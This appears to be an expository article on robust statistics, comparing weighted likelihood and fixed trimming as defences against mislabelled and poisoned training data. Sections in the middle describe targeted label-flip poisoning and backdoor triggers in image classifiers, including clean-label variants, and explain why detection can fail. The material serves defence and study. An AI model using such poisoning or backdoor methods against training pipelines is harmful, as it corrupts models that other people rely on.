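# Weighted likelihood and fixed trimming as ways to discount mislabelled and poisoned training data

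## Bad training data and the two ways to discount it

Robust statistics is the part of statistics concerned with estimates that stay near the truth when some of the data are wrong. Two of its methods treat suspect observations differently. Fixed trimming discards a share of the data chosen in advance, usually the observations that fit worst, whether or not anything is wrong with them. Weighted likelihood multiplies each observation's pull on the fit by a weight between 0 and 1, and lowers the weight only where the data and the fitted model disagree. Statisticians worked both out on small problems, such as finding the centre of a set of measurements. People who train neural networks and language models have a version of the same problem, because labellers make mistakes and attackers can slip examples into training sets. (Machine learning says "example" where statistics says "observation";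 the words mean the same thing.)

Suppose ten readings of one quantity are recorded as 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 103, where the last is a mistyped 10.3. Their mean is 19.31, nearly twice the largest correct reading. Dropping the lowest and highest readings and averaging the other eight gives 10.05. Assigning the 103 zero weight and the other nine full weight gives 10.01. Either result is good enough for most purposes.

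If the typing error is corrected, the mean of all ten readings is 10.04. Trimming still discards two good readings, a 9.7 and a 10.3, and returns 10.05 as before. Weighting need not discard any, because no reading stands out any more and every weight can stay at or near 1.

### Likelihood and the score

"The data and the model disagree" has a meaning only once there is a model. Suppose each reading is the true value θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.2, which is about the spread of the corrected readings. For any candidate θ, the model then assigns a probability density to each reading. The likelihood of θ is the product of those densities over all the readings, and maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The derivative of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to θ is its score, which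 in this model is

u(x; θ) = (x − θ) / 0.2²

The score measures how strongly an observation pulls on the estimate, and in which direction. At θ = 10, a reading of 10.3 has a score of 7.5, a reading of 9.7 has a score of −7.5, and the reading of 103 has a score of 2,325. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ at which the scores sum to zero, which under this model is the ordinary mean. The scores of the nine good readings cancel the score of the 103 only at θ = 19.31.

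Weighted likelihood changes one thing in that equation. It solves

w₁u(x₁; θ) + w₂u(x₂; θ) + … + wₙu(xₙ; θ) = 0

where each w measures how well the data and the fitted model agree at that observation. The weights depend on the fit and the fit depends on the weights, so in practice one starts from a guess, computes weights, refits and repeats. Majumder, Biswas and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Inference Based on a New Weighted Likelihood Approach*, describe the aim as downweighting "only if it is necessary". One of their data sets comes from an experiment on fruit flies, which counted how many daughters of each chemically exposed male carried a lethal mutation. Thirty-three males had zero, one or two such daughters, and one had 91. Under a Poisson model, the standard one for counts, maximum likelihood puts the average at 3.06. Without the odd male it is 0.394. The weighted estimate, computed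 with all 34 males included, is 0.395.

An outlier is harder to judge when it is less extreme than a 91 among zeros and ones. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reanalysed ten differences in sleep gained under two drugs, which textbooks had long used as an example of normal data. Nine of the values lie between 0.0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58. It falls to 1.40 if the lowest and highest values are dropped, and to 1.24 if only the 4.6 is dropped. We cannot tell from the ten numbers alone whether the 4.6 was a mistake or came from a patient who responded unusually well.

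Such cases are the reason to use weights between 0 and 1. According to Hampel, simulations at Princeton found that rules which either keep or reject an observation did about as well as smooth ones when the errors lay far from the other data. The keep-or-reject rules did considerably worse when the data had somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution, because there is then no clear boundary between good and bad observations.

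### Four measures of an estimator

The usual model of bad data is a mixture. With G for the distribution one wants to learn about and H for anything else whatever, the data come from

F = (1 − ε) G + ε H

so that each observation is good with probability 1 − ε and can take any value otherwise. The share ε is the contamination rate; in the ten readings it is one in ten. Hampel, who credits this model to Peter Huber, collected estimates of ε from practice. A spot check of medical data in a clinic turned up 8–12% gross errors. Seismogram readings had 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. He concluded that 5–10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". These are old figures, some of them hearsay, and they say little about the error rate in any modern training set, but they do show why statisticians stopped treating clean data as the normal case.

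Guarding against contamination makes estimates less precise when the data are clean. This loss can be measured using Fisher information, the variance of the score at the true θ. In the example, each reading has a Fisher information of 1/0.2² = 25, so ten readings have 250. No unbiased estimator can have a variance below the reciprocal, 1/250 = 0.004, or a standard error below about 0.063. The mean of ten clean readings reaches that limit exactly.

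An estimator's efficiency is the lowest attainable variance divided by its own variance. The median's efficiency on normal data is about 64% in large samples, so the median of 100 readings is roughly as precise as the mean of 64. Hampel gives an efficiency of about 95% for a mean with 10% trimmed from each end. This trimmed mean discards a fifth of the observations but loses only about a twentieth of the efficiency, because the discarded values still help determine which observations count as the middle.

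Maximum likelihood is fully efficient in large samples under certain conditions, including that the model is correct. *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (Stigler, 2008) traces the long effort to establish these conditions, including an unpublished 1930 attempt by the statistician R. A. Fisher. Hampel cites a calculation by John Tukey in which a tenth of the readings have three times the usual spread, a mild fault that would be hard to spot by eye. The mean's efficiency drops to about 70%, below the median's, while a mean with 6% trimmed stays above roughly 95%.

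Efficiency concerns clean or nearly clean data. The influence function describes what one bad point does. For an estimator T, a distribution F and a location x, it is the limit of

[T((1 − ε)F + ε·(a point mass at x)) − T(F)] / ε

as ε shrinks to zero: the first-order effect of adding a tiny amount of data at x. For the mean this is simply x minus the current mean. If the good readings centre on 10, the influence of a reading at 103 is 93, and making such readings a tenth of the data moves the mean by 9.3. There is no limit to how large this can get. For the median there is one, because moving a reading from 103 to 1,030 leaves the median where it was.

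Majumder and colleagues prove that, when the model is correct, their weighted likelihood estimator has the same influence function as maximum likelihood. This makes it look no more robust, yet it gave almost no weight to the male with 91 affected daughters. The influence function measures the effect of a vanishingly small amount of bad data, which creates no visible disagreement with the model, so the weights stay at 1. The weights fall once bad data make up a real share of the sample. Majumder and colleagues conclude that the influence function is a poor guide to the robustness of their method and turn to second-order effects.

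At the opposite extreme, the breakdown point is the largest share of bad data an estimator can take before its error can become arbitrarily large. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the concept to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since a single bad reading can shift it by any amount. Dropping the highest and lowest of ten readings protects against one bad reading but not against two. If the 10.2 had also been entered as 102, the trimmed mean would be 21.5. The median of ten readings can tolerate four bad ones.

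The breakdown point cannot reach one half for estimators that shift along with the data, as all of these do. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) give a short proof, and *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) also treats one half as the ceiling. The reason is that if five readings are near 10 and five are near 103, nothing in the numbers shows which five are the errors.

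### Three kinds of bad data

In classification, the error is often in the label, as when a photograph of a dog is marked "cat". How the label came to be wrong matters a good deal.

Random labelling errors are the mildest case. Suppose chance flips each label in a two-class problem with probability p, below one half, regardless of the example. A classifier whose true error rate is r will disagree with the recorded labels at the rate

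r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p = p + (1 − 2p)r

which rises with r. With p = 0.2, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of the recorded labels, and one that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. The better classifier still looks better. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so it takes more data to see it, but enough data will do. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, builds the classical theory on this preservation of order. He also notes that real labellers err more often near the boundary between classes. That is awkward for any method that discounts whatever fits badly, because honest hard cases fit badly too.

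An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do much more damage than random noise with the same number of errors. Diochnos separates poisoning from noise by how the examples are chosen. Under noise, a random process decides which examples are open to tampering, while a poisoning attacker picks the targets and has a budget fixed in advance. If 60 of 1,000 product reviews concern one brand, an attacker with a budget of 5% can flip 50 of those 60 labels. Most of the brand's labels are then wrong, and a method that discounts disagreement may well discount the ten correctly labelled reviews. This can happen even though overall contamination is only 5%, far below the four bad readings in ten that the median can tolerate.

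Another kind of bad data plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the earliest case was a 2017 attack that added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Such examples are consistent with one another, so the model fits them very well once it has learned to associate the patch with the target class. In "clean-label" versions the attacker doesn't change the labels, so there may be no wrong label to find.

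In theory, learners are also much less able to withstand an attacker who can replace whole examples. Diochnos presents Kearns and Li's result that a learner required to get its error below 5% on any distribution cannot tolerate even 4.8% of examples being replaced this way. In the proof, two candidate rules differ only on one rare case that makes up 5% of the honest data. The adversary supplies that case with the wrong label as often as it appears in the honest data with the right one, so no amount of data can show which rule is correct. The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it does not predict what happens on an ordinary data set, because the proof uses a worst case built for the purpose.

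More data or gentle discounting may be enough to handle random errors. Targeted flips require a way to tell which of two conflicting groups is correctly labelled, and backdoors require a sign of corruption other than a bad fit. NIST says cleaning methods rely on the insight that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. It lists training with a trimmed loss among the defences against attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, and calls attacks on a few chosen targets "notoriously challenging to defend against".

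### Does the weighting idea carry over?

Two things have to hold for weighting to be the better choice in machine learning. The first is that it keeps full efficiency on clean data. Agostinelli, Basu and colleagues (2025) state in *A Weighted Likelihood Approach Based on Statistical Data Depths* that this requires the limiting weight to equal 1 at every possible observation when the model is correct. They prove that their own estimator then matches maximum likelihood in large samples. At ordinary sample sizes, chance alone produces some disagreement between data and model, which affects the weights. In simulations by Majumder and colleagues with 30 clean normal readings, the mean squared error was 0.0385 for weighted likelihood and 0.0339 for maximum likelihood, a difference of about 14%.

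The other is that "incompatible with the fitted model" still means "corrupted" when the model is a large neural network. It does in the ten readings, because a model with a single unknown cannot move towards the 103 without moving away from the other nine. A model with ten unknowns, one per reading, would fit every reading exactly, including the 103, so none would be incompatible with it. Neural networks can come close to that. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which deep networks reached zero training error on completely random labels.

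*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested how well flipped labels can be detected when an attack plants a backdoor in an image classifier by changing 3% of the labels and nothing else. Each image was scored by how many of its nearest neighbours carried a different label, with distance measured in a network's internal features. Detection was measured as the chance that a flipped example gets a higher suspicion score than an untouched one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with features from a public network not trained on them. The test used neighbour counts rather than likelihood weights, and it covered only one pair of classes, dogs relabelled as cats. The same type of network trained on clean labels reached 0.995, which suggests that detection failed because the network had fitted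 the bad labels, not because of the type of network.

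## Fixed trimming: how it works and what it guarantees

The trimmed mean, the simplest form of fixed trimming, is the average of n readings after the k smallest and the k largest are dropped. With k = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and with k as large as possible it is the median. The trimmed mean's guarantee holds for any kind of bad data, even data an attacker chose after seeing all the other readings, as long as no more than k readings are bad.

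Suppose at most k of the readings are bad. A bad reading that survives the trimming has at least k readings above it in the sorted list. At most k − 1 of those can be bad, so at least one is good, and the same is true of the readings below it. Every surviving bad reading therefore lies between two good ones, which limits the harm it can do. With k + 1 bad readings the protection can fail, as it did when the bad readings included 102 as well as 103.

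John Tukey proposed the trimmed mean for contaminated data in 1962. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, work out how much to trim when an attacker can replace a share ε of the readings. For a result that holds with probability 1 − α, they set k to εn + log(4/α), with rounding. With 1,000 readings, a contamination rate of 5% and 99% confidence, that means dropping 56 from each end. The error is then at most a constant times

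σ√ε + σ√(log(4/α)/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the clean data. Without further assumptions about the clean data, no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The second term shrinks as the sample grows, but the first does not. Clean data with standard deviation σ can have a share ε of their values about σ/√ε from the rest. Those values shift the mean by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε, and an attacker can delete or fake them without being detected. For readings with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a contamination rate of one in ten, σ√ε is 0.063. The mean of a million clean readings would have a standard error of 0.0002, but under attack the uncertainty would stay on the order of 0.063. If the clean data are known to be normal, the uncertainty that remains in large samples falls to the order of σε, according to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*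 (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019).

Trimming can also help when no data are corrupted. Oliveira and colleagues show that if clean data have heavy tails, the trimmed mean has error bounds like those for normal data, which the ordinary mean lacks. The share trimmed can shrink to zero as the sample grows.

### From means to models

In regression there are no two ends to trim from, because whether a point is extreme depends on the line one fits. Peter Rousseeuw's least trimmed squares, from 1984, chooses the line and the observations together. It looks for the line that minimises

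r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎

where the terms are the h smallest squared residuals. A typical choice is h = 0.75n, which lets the fit withstand up to 25% of outlying cases, according to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026).

The method also works for a single mean. With h = 9, it drops the 103 from the ten readings and returns 10.01. If someone corrects the typing error, it still has to drop one reading, the 9.7, and returns 10.08 instead of the full mean of 10.04.

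Trimmed likelihood replaces the squared residual with the negative log-likelihood, so the same method works for counts and yes/no outcomes. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) points out that least trimmed squares is maximum likelihood under a model in which h observations are good and the rest are outliers. Under that model it is also fully efficient in large samples, but the user has to specify h.

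### The alternating algorithm

One cannot find the best subset by trying them all. There are about 2 × 10²³ ways to keep 75 observations out of 100. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) develops a branch-and-bound search for the exact answer, but the usual approach is to alternate:

1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. Compute every example's loss under the current fit, and keep the h examples with the smallest losses.
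3. Refit to those h examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the kept set stops changing.

Write L(S, θ) for the total loss of the kept set S under the fit θ. Step 2 changes S and leaves θ alone. The h smallest losses cannot add up to more than any other h losses, including those of the previous kept set. Step 3 changes θ and leaves S alone, and refitting means choosing the θ with the lowest total loss on S. So in every round

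L(S_new, θ_new) ≤ L(S_new, θ_old) ≤ L(S_old, θ_old)

and since there are finitely many subsets, the process must stop. On the ten readings it starts from the mean of 19.31 and drops the 103. The sum of squares for the other nine is 778.5 at that point, and refitting brings it down to 0.29. The next round changes nothing.

The algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution even though its objective never rises. For example, with six readings of 10, four of 103 and h = 6, the result depends on the starting point. Starting from the overall mean of 47.2, the algorithm keeps the six 10s and stops at the right answer, with a sum of squares of zero. Starting from 103, it keeps the four 103s and two of the 10s, whose mean is 72. The 103s are still the closest readings to 72, so it stops there, with a sum of squares of 11,532.

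Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, trace this heuristic back to Legendre and prove that it often works anyway. They assume an attacker who inspects the sample and replaces a share ε of the labels with arbitrary values. For linear regression with normal noise of standard deviation σ, the coefficients at which the algorithm stops are within a constant times σε log(1/ε) of the true ones, close to the best possible order of σε. Some earlier analyses guaranteed only an error of order σ, which does not shrink as ε falls, and another guaranteed an error of order σ√ε.

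This guarantee holds only if the contamination rate is small and supplied to the algorithm, the sample is large relative to the number of input variables, the inputs don't have heavy tails, and the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged. An observation with an extreme input can pull the fitted line towards itself and end up with a small residual, so ranking by fit may not catch it. Awasthi and colleagues handle that case by first filtering out abnormal inputs, which requires knowing the covariance of the clean ones.

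### Trimming by loss in practice

In *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming*, Cederberg, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to 2,000 training images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The model reached 99.1% accuracy on separate test images. They then adversarially flipped 1% of the training labels, and accuracy fell to 89.3%. A trimmed fit on the corrupted data, with a budget of 5%, raised accuracy to 98.4%.

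All 20 flipped images received zero weight. Since the budget was 100 images, the fit also discarded the equivalent of 80 correctly labelled ones. Cederberg and colleagues tried only one budget, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap of 0.7 percentage points comes from discarding correctly labelled images. Still, mislabelling one image in a hundred did much more damage to the ordinary fit than to the trimmed one, which it barely affected even though the budget was five times too large.

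A deep network can fit a 0 labelled as a 1 more easily than a logistic regression on pixels can, and once it has, the wrong label no longer has a high loss. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) therefore stopped the first rounds of training early, ranked the images by loss at that point, and retrained from scratch on those with the lowest loss. They stopped early because, in their experiments, networks fitted the correctly labelled images before the others.

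On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, trimming raised accuracy from 62.0% to 81.0% when 40% of the labels were systematically wrong, meaning that all the mislabelled examples in a class had the same wrong label. With 30% random errors, trimming raised it from 73.6% to 88.2%. Training on only the correctly labelled examples gave 90.1% and 90.7%, respectively. The proof that the loss never rises from one round to the next does not apply here, because a network retrained from a new random start may not reach a lower loss. Shen and Sanghavi's theory covers generalised linear models, and requires the share of examples kept to be smaller than the share that are clean.

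Fixed trimming is still used. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) describes a version for fine-tuning a language model. It might keep the 75% of sentences with the lowest loss in each of five passes through the data, and treat a sentence as noisy if every pass excludes it.

In other recent tests, the results depended heavily on the type of error. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) compares trimming with Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals without removing them. With 40 inputs, 200 observations and 10% adversarial contamination, trimming had the lower error over 50,000 repetitions, although Huber regression had outperformed least trimmed squares in an earlier study.

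*Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) reports a less favourable case, even though it set the trimming budget to the true contamination rate. Trimming was the best method when the label errors were random normal noise. When the errors were adversarial and all the same size, the corrupted examples didn't fit worse than the clean ones, so trimming discarded clean examples as often as corrupted ones despite the correct budget. On 84% of random seeds, it did worse than fitting all the data.

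### Filtering by direction

In high dimensions, bad data can do a lot of damage without any single point looking odd. In normal data with 10,000 coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, almost every point lies about 100 units from the mean, because the small deviations in all the coordinates add up. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can put all of those points 100 units out in the same direction. This moves the mean by one unit, yet no bad point is further from the centre than a typical good one.

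The bad points do stand out as a group, because they raise the variance along their shared direction from 1 to about 100. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of algorithms, called filters, that exploit this. A filter finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is no larger than clean data would produce, it returns the mean. Otherwise it removes points that lie far out in that direction and repeats the process. Some bad points may survive, but only if they have little combined effect on the mean.

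*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea from means to fitted models. The algorithm trains a model as usual. It then computes the gradient of each example's loss, which for a likelihood model is the score with its sign reversed, and subtracts the average gradient. Next it finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and gives each example an outlier score equal to the square of its gradient's component in that direction. It removes examples with high outlier scores and retrains. An example with a modest loss can still get a high outlier score if many other examples have gradients that point in a similar direction.

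SEVER's theory allows an attacker to inspect the data and replace a share ε of whole examples, inputs included. If the gradients of the good examples have variance at most σ² in every direction, SEVER finds a point where the size of the true average gradient is at most on the order of σ√ε. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters. Running SEVER requires knowing σ beforehand, because σ determines when the variance counts as excessive.

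The experiments used support vector machines (a type of linear classifier) and ridge regression, so they are weak evidence about deep networks. On a set of spam emails with 1% contamination, the worst of 96 attacks raised SEVER's test error to 7.3%, from 3% on clean data. The competing methods, which included trimming by loss, had worst-case errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. On synthetic classification data with 1.5% contamination, one attack raised the error of loss-based trimming above 30%, while SEVER's error stayed close to the 5.8% achieved on clean data. In the regression tests, most of the competing methods did worse than removing nothing, because they removed mainly good points, which left the bad ones with more influence.

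At 3% contamination, 6 of the 48 attacks on SEVER caused much larger errors, up to 13.5%. Some of the bad emails were correctly classified at first, so their gradients were zero and SEVER could detect them only after removing others. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less. *GradSentry* (2026) applies a related method to language-model fine-tuning, scoring each example by the spectrum of its own gradient.

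### Hard or soft, fixed or data-driven

A method can allow fractional weights and still be fixed trimming, so the difference that matters between trimming and weighted likelihood is not whether they remove points entirely or only discount them. In the digits example, each image could have any weight between 0 and 1, and the weights had to sum to 95% of the sample size. For a given fit, the total loss is linear in the weights, so the minimum gives full weight to the images with the smallest losses until the weights reach that total. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) derives the same result for a wider class of problems.

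Filters can also be soft, reducing the weight of points instead of removing them. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane call deterministic reweighting, each point loses a fraction of its weight in proportion to its score. The guarantees are similar to those for removal, but the method tends to be slower. The proof in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) depends on the filter taking more weight from bad points than from good ones. Since bad points make up at most a fraction ε of the data, the good ones lose less than ε of the total weight.

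What separates the methods is how they decide how much to discount:

| Method | Treatment of suspect examples | What sets the amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean, least trimmed squares, trimmed likelihood | Removal | A budget |
| Trimmed logistic regression | Weights, in effect removal | A budget |
| SEVER, as tested | Removal | A budget |
| SEVER, in theory | Removal | Excess variance in the gradients |
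| Reweighting filter | Lower weights | Excess variance in the data |
| Weighted likelihood | Lower weights | Disagreement with the fitted model |

SEVER appears twice because Diakonikolas and colleagues simplified it for their experiments. They dropped the variance test and removed a fixed share of the examples in each round. In the regression experiments, they ran four rounds and set this share to half the true contamination rate. Their results therefore support ranking examples by gradient direction, but don't show how well the variance test works as a stopping rule.

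### Setting the budget

A budget that is too low can be as bad as none. If the ten readings contain both a 102 and a 103, least trimmed squares with a budget of one drops the 103 and returns 20.21. With a budget of two, it returns 9.99. A budget that is too high discards good data, starting with unusual but correct examples, because the method removes whatever fits worst.

Shen and Sanghavi measured the second kind of mistake on a small subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They set the kept share 5, 10 or 15 percentage points below the true share of correct labels. The figures are test accuracies in percent:

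| Correct labels | No trimming | 5 points below | 10 points below | 15 points below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, systematic errors | 66.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 |
| 30%, random errors | 80.9 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 68.0 |
| 90%, random errors | 92.5 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 90.3 |

When many labels were systematically wrong, even a trimming budget that was far too large gave much better results than no trimming. When only 30% of the labels were correct, keeping 15 percentage points too little data meant training on 15% of it, and accuracy fell well below that of the untrimmed network. When only 10% of the labels were wrong and the errors were random, trimming gave no benefit at any of these budgets.

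The budget matters less in some settings. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) varied the contamination rate that several estimators assumed from 1% to 46% when the true rate was 20%, and most performed almost identically across that range. Some of them use the assumed rate only to set how many points to prune per round, so they can make up for a low value by running more rounds. One estimator got worse when the assumed rate was too low. By contrast, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) found that on clean preference data for language models, an oversized budget moved the model further from the clean-data result under hard trimming than under a softer version.

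Since at least 1971, statisticians have tried to choose the budget from the data. Oliveira and colleagues note that the theory for the trimmed mean requires much stronger assumptions, such as a symmetric distribution, when the budget is chosen this way. *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (2026) addresses the same problem for a trimming method that estimates how several variables vary together.

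*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for choosing the budget when the true contamination rate α is unknown. It applies to any estimator whose error is at most f(β) when run with a budget β of at least α, where f is a known increasing function. The method runs the estimator with many budgets and picks the smallest budget β whose estimate is within f(β) + f(β′) of the estimate from every larger budget β′. Any two budgets β and β′ that are both at least α must meet this condition, because their estimates are within f(β) and f(β′) of the truth.

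The true rate α passes this test, so the chosen budget is no larger than α. The chosen estimate is then within 2f(α) of the estimate for α, which is itself within f(α) of the truth. The total error is at most 3f(α), or three times the guarantee one would have had by knowing α from the start. (In practice one tries a grid of budgets, which adds a little to the error.)

This method requires knowing f, which for the trimmed mean depends on σ. Jain and colleagues prove that estimating a mean requires knowing at least one of α and σ. They argue from an example like this one. Suppose 90 readings are 0 and 10 are 21. The data could be clean with a mean of 2.1, or the true value could always be 0 with a tenth of the readings corrupted. One cannot tell which from the readings alone. Knowing that at most 5% of the readings are bad would rule out the second explanation, and knowing that good readings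 have a standard deviation below 1 would rule out the first.

A model of the clean data can supply the missing information too. If the readings are counts from a Poisson distribution, the mean also determines the spread. With a mean of 2.1, the chance of a single 21 is less than one in a trillion, so the ten 21s must be errors, and we can conclude this without setting a budget.

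## How weighted likelihood sets each weight

The conclusion about the ten 21s came from comparing their count with the count the Poisson model predicts. Weighted likelihood makes this kind of comparison at every observation. Each comparison gives a residual, which is zero where the data and the fitted model agree. A weight function turns the residual into a weight between 0 and 1, and solving the weighted score equation with these weights gives the next fit.

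Majumder and colleagues name Peter Green's 1984 work as one of the first attempts to weight likelihood contributions by the discrepancy between data and model. In 1994, Field and Smith proposed giving less weight to observations outside a central range of the fitted distribution. Most later versions of weighted likelihood also draw on separate research on distances between distributions.

### From a distance to a weight

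Instead of maximising a likelihood, one can choose the θ whose model distribution lies closest to the observed one. There are many ways to measure closeness, and in a large class of them everything depends on one quantity, the Pearson residual:

δ(x) = (share of the data at x) / (share the model predicts at x) − 1

In the fruit-fly data, 3 of the 34 males (8.8%) had two affected daughters. A Poisson model with a mean of 0.394 predicts 5.2%, so δ is 0.69. For the male with 91 affected daughters, the predicted share is about 10⁻¹⁷⁷ and δ is around 10¹⁷⁵. If a value is rarer in the data than the model predicts, δ is negative, but never below −1.

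Kuchibhotla and Basu, in *A Minimum Distance Weighted Likelihood Method of Estimation*, set out how a distance leads to a weight. Take a convex function C with C(0) = 0, and measure the distance between the data density g and the model density f by

∫ C(δ(x)) f(x) dx

Differentiating with respect to θ and setting the result to zero gives

∫ A(δ(x)) ∇f(x) dx = 0, where A(δ) = (δ + 1) C′(δ) − C(δ)

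and ∇f is the derivative of f with respect to θ. The function A is the residual adjustment function. Total probability is always 1, so the integral of ∇f is zero, and one can replace A with A + 1 without changing the equation. The score u is ∇f / f, so ∇f equals u·f, and by the definition of δ, f equals g/(δ + 1). Substituting both gives

∫ [(A(δ) + 1) / (δ + 1)] u(x) g(x) dx = 0

If we average this over the observations instead of integrating over g, we get the weighted likelihood equation, and the expression in square brackets is the weight. If A(δ) = δ, every weight is 1 and the method is maximum likelihood.

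Marianthi Markatou, Ayanendranath Basu and Bruce Lindsay developed the weighted version for discrete data in *Weighted likelihood estimation equations* (1997), and for continuous data a year later. Agostinelli and Markatou (1998), in *A one-step robust estimator for regression*, write the weight as

w = min(1, [A(δ) + 1]₊ / (δ + 1))

where the subscript + means that a negative value becomes zero. One common choice for A comes from the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two densities. It has A(δ) = 2(√(δ + 1) − 1), and the weight simplifies to

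w = 1 − (1 − 1/√(δ + 1))²

as long as the data density is at least a quarter of the model density. Below a quarter, the weight is zero. The symmetric chi-squared distance gives w = 1 − δ²/(δ + 2)², and a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence has A(δ) = log(δ + 1). The table shows the weights for all three.

| Data density relative to the model | δ | Hellinger | Symmetric chi-squared | Kullback–Leibler |
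| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | −0.5 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Equal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 10 times | 9 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 times | 99 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

All three curves are flat at δ = 0. For small δ the Hellinger weight is roughly 1 − δ²/4, so a chance excess of 10% lowers an observation's weight by only about a quarter of a percent. This flatness makes full efficiency on clean data possible. Lindsay's *Efficiency Versus Robustness* showed that the trade-off between efficiency and robustness depends on the shape of A rather than on the influence function. The curvature of A at zero determines second-order measures of both, and its behaviour for large δ determines the breakdown point. The Hellinger and symmetric chi-squared weights have the same curvature at zero, but at δ = 99 the Hellinger weight is nearly five times as large.

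Replacing the integral with a sum over the observations makes the calculation much easier, but Kuchibhotla and Basu point out that Markatou's estimators then do not minimise a proper objective function. Weighted likelihood in this form therefore has no quantity to track like the total loss in trimming, which never rises under the alternating algorithm. It also has no objective for choosing between solutions if the equation has several. Kuchibhotla and Basu's own version restores an objective by estimating the distance itself as an average over the observations, so that its derivative is a weighted score equation.

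### Smoothing continuous data

The share of the data at x is easy to find for counts but not for continuous measurements, because a reading of 10.13 may occur once or not at all. The usual solution is a kernel density estimate, which replaces each observation with a narrow bump of width h, the bandwidth, and averages the bumps.

Smoothing makes the data look more spread out than they are. If readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the bumps are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smoothed data have a standard deviation of about 0.224. A correct model would then appear to be wrong. Basu and Lindsay, in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models*, therefore smoothed the model with the same kernel as the data, so that the two agree when the model is right. The Pearson residual becomes

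δ(x) = (smoothed data density at x) / (smoothed model density at x) − 1

The bandwidth h controls how sensitive the weights are. Saraceno, Agostinelli and Greco (2020), in *Robust Estimation for Multivariate Wrapped Models*, explain that a large h brings all residuals close to zero and all weights close to 1. With a small h, a few stray observations produce tall peaks in the estimated density where the model predicts few observations, so those observations get lower weights.

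The user must still choose h, much as a user of trimming must choose a budget. Agostinelli and Markatou choose it by supposing that 20% of the data lie three standard deviations from the centre and requiring that those observations get a weight of 0.20. For normal data and Hellinger weights, this gives an h of about 0.18 standard deviations. Unlike a trimming budget, the 20% only sets how sharply the method reacts to outlying observations, and the method discards nothing if no observations lie that far out.

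### Comparing tails instead of densities

Biswas and colleagues proposed a way to avoid density estimation in 2015, and Majumder and colleagues worked out its theory. Their residual compares the share of the data at or beyond a point with the share the model predicts there. In the lower half of the fitted distribution it is

τ(x) = Fₙ(x) / F(x) − 1

where Fₙ(x) is the share of observations at or below x and F(x) is the model's probability of a value at or below x. In the upper half it is

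τ(x) = Sₙ(x) / S(x) − 1

where Sₙ(x) and S(x) are the corresponding shares at or above x. Counting observations needs no bandwidth. It also avoids a problem with quantities that cannot be negative, such as rainfall, where kernel bumps near zero spill over into impossible values. (The method also allows one to give full weight to a central part of the distribution and check only the tails, but in their main results Majumder and colleagues check everything.)

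The weight function must equal 1 at τ = 0, be flat there, and fall towards zero as τ grows. It should also be small at τ = −1. Biswas and colleagues used exp(−aτ²). Majumder and colleagues wanted more flexible shapes and built them from probability densities with a single peak. A gamma density with shape a and scale 1/(a − 1) is proportional to

t^(a−1) exp(−(a − 1)t)

and has its peak at t = 1. Setting t = τ + 1 moves the peak to τ = 0, and dividing by the height of the peak makes the largest weight 1. The result is

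w(τ) = (τ + 1)^(a−1) exp(−(a − 1)τ)

As *a* falls to 1, every weight goes to 1 and the method becomes maximum likelihood. The discounting gets stronger as *a* increases. Majumder and colleagues mostly use values between 1.01 and 1.1.

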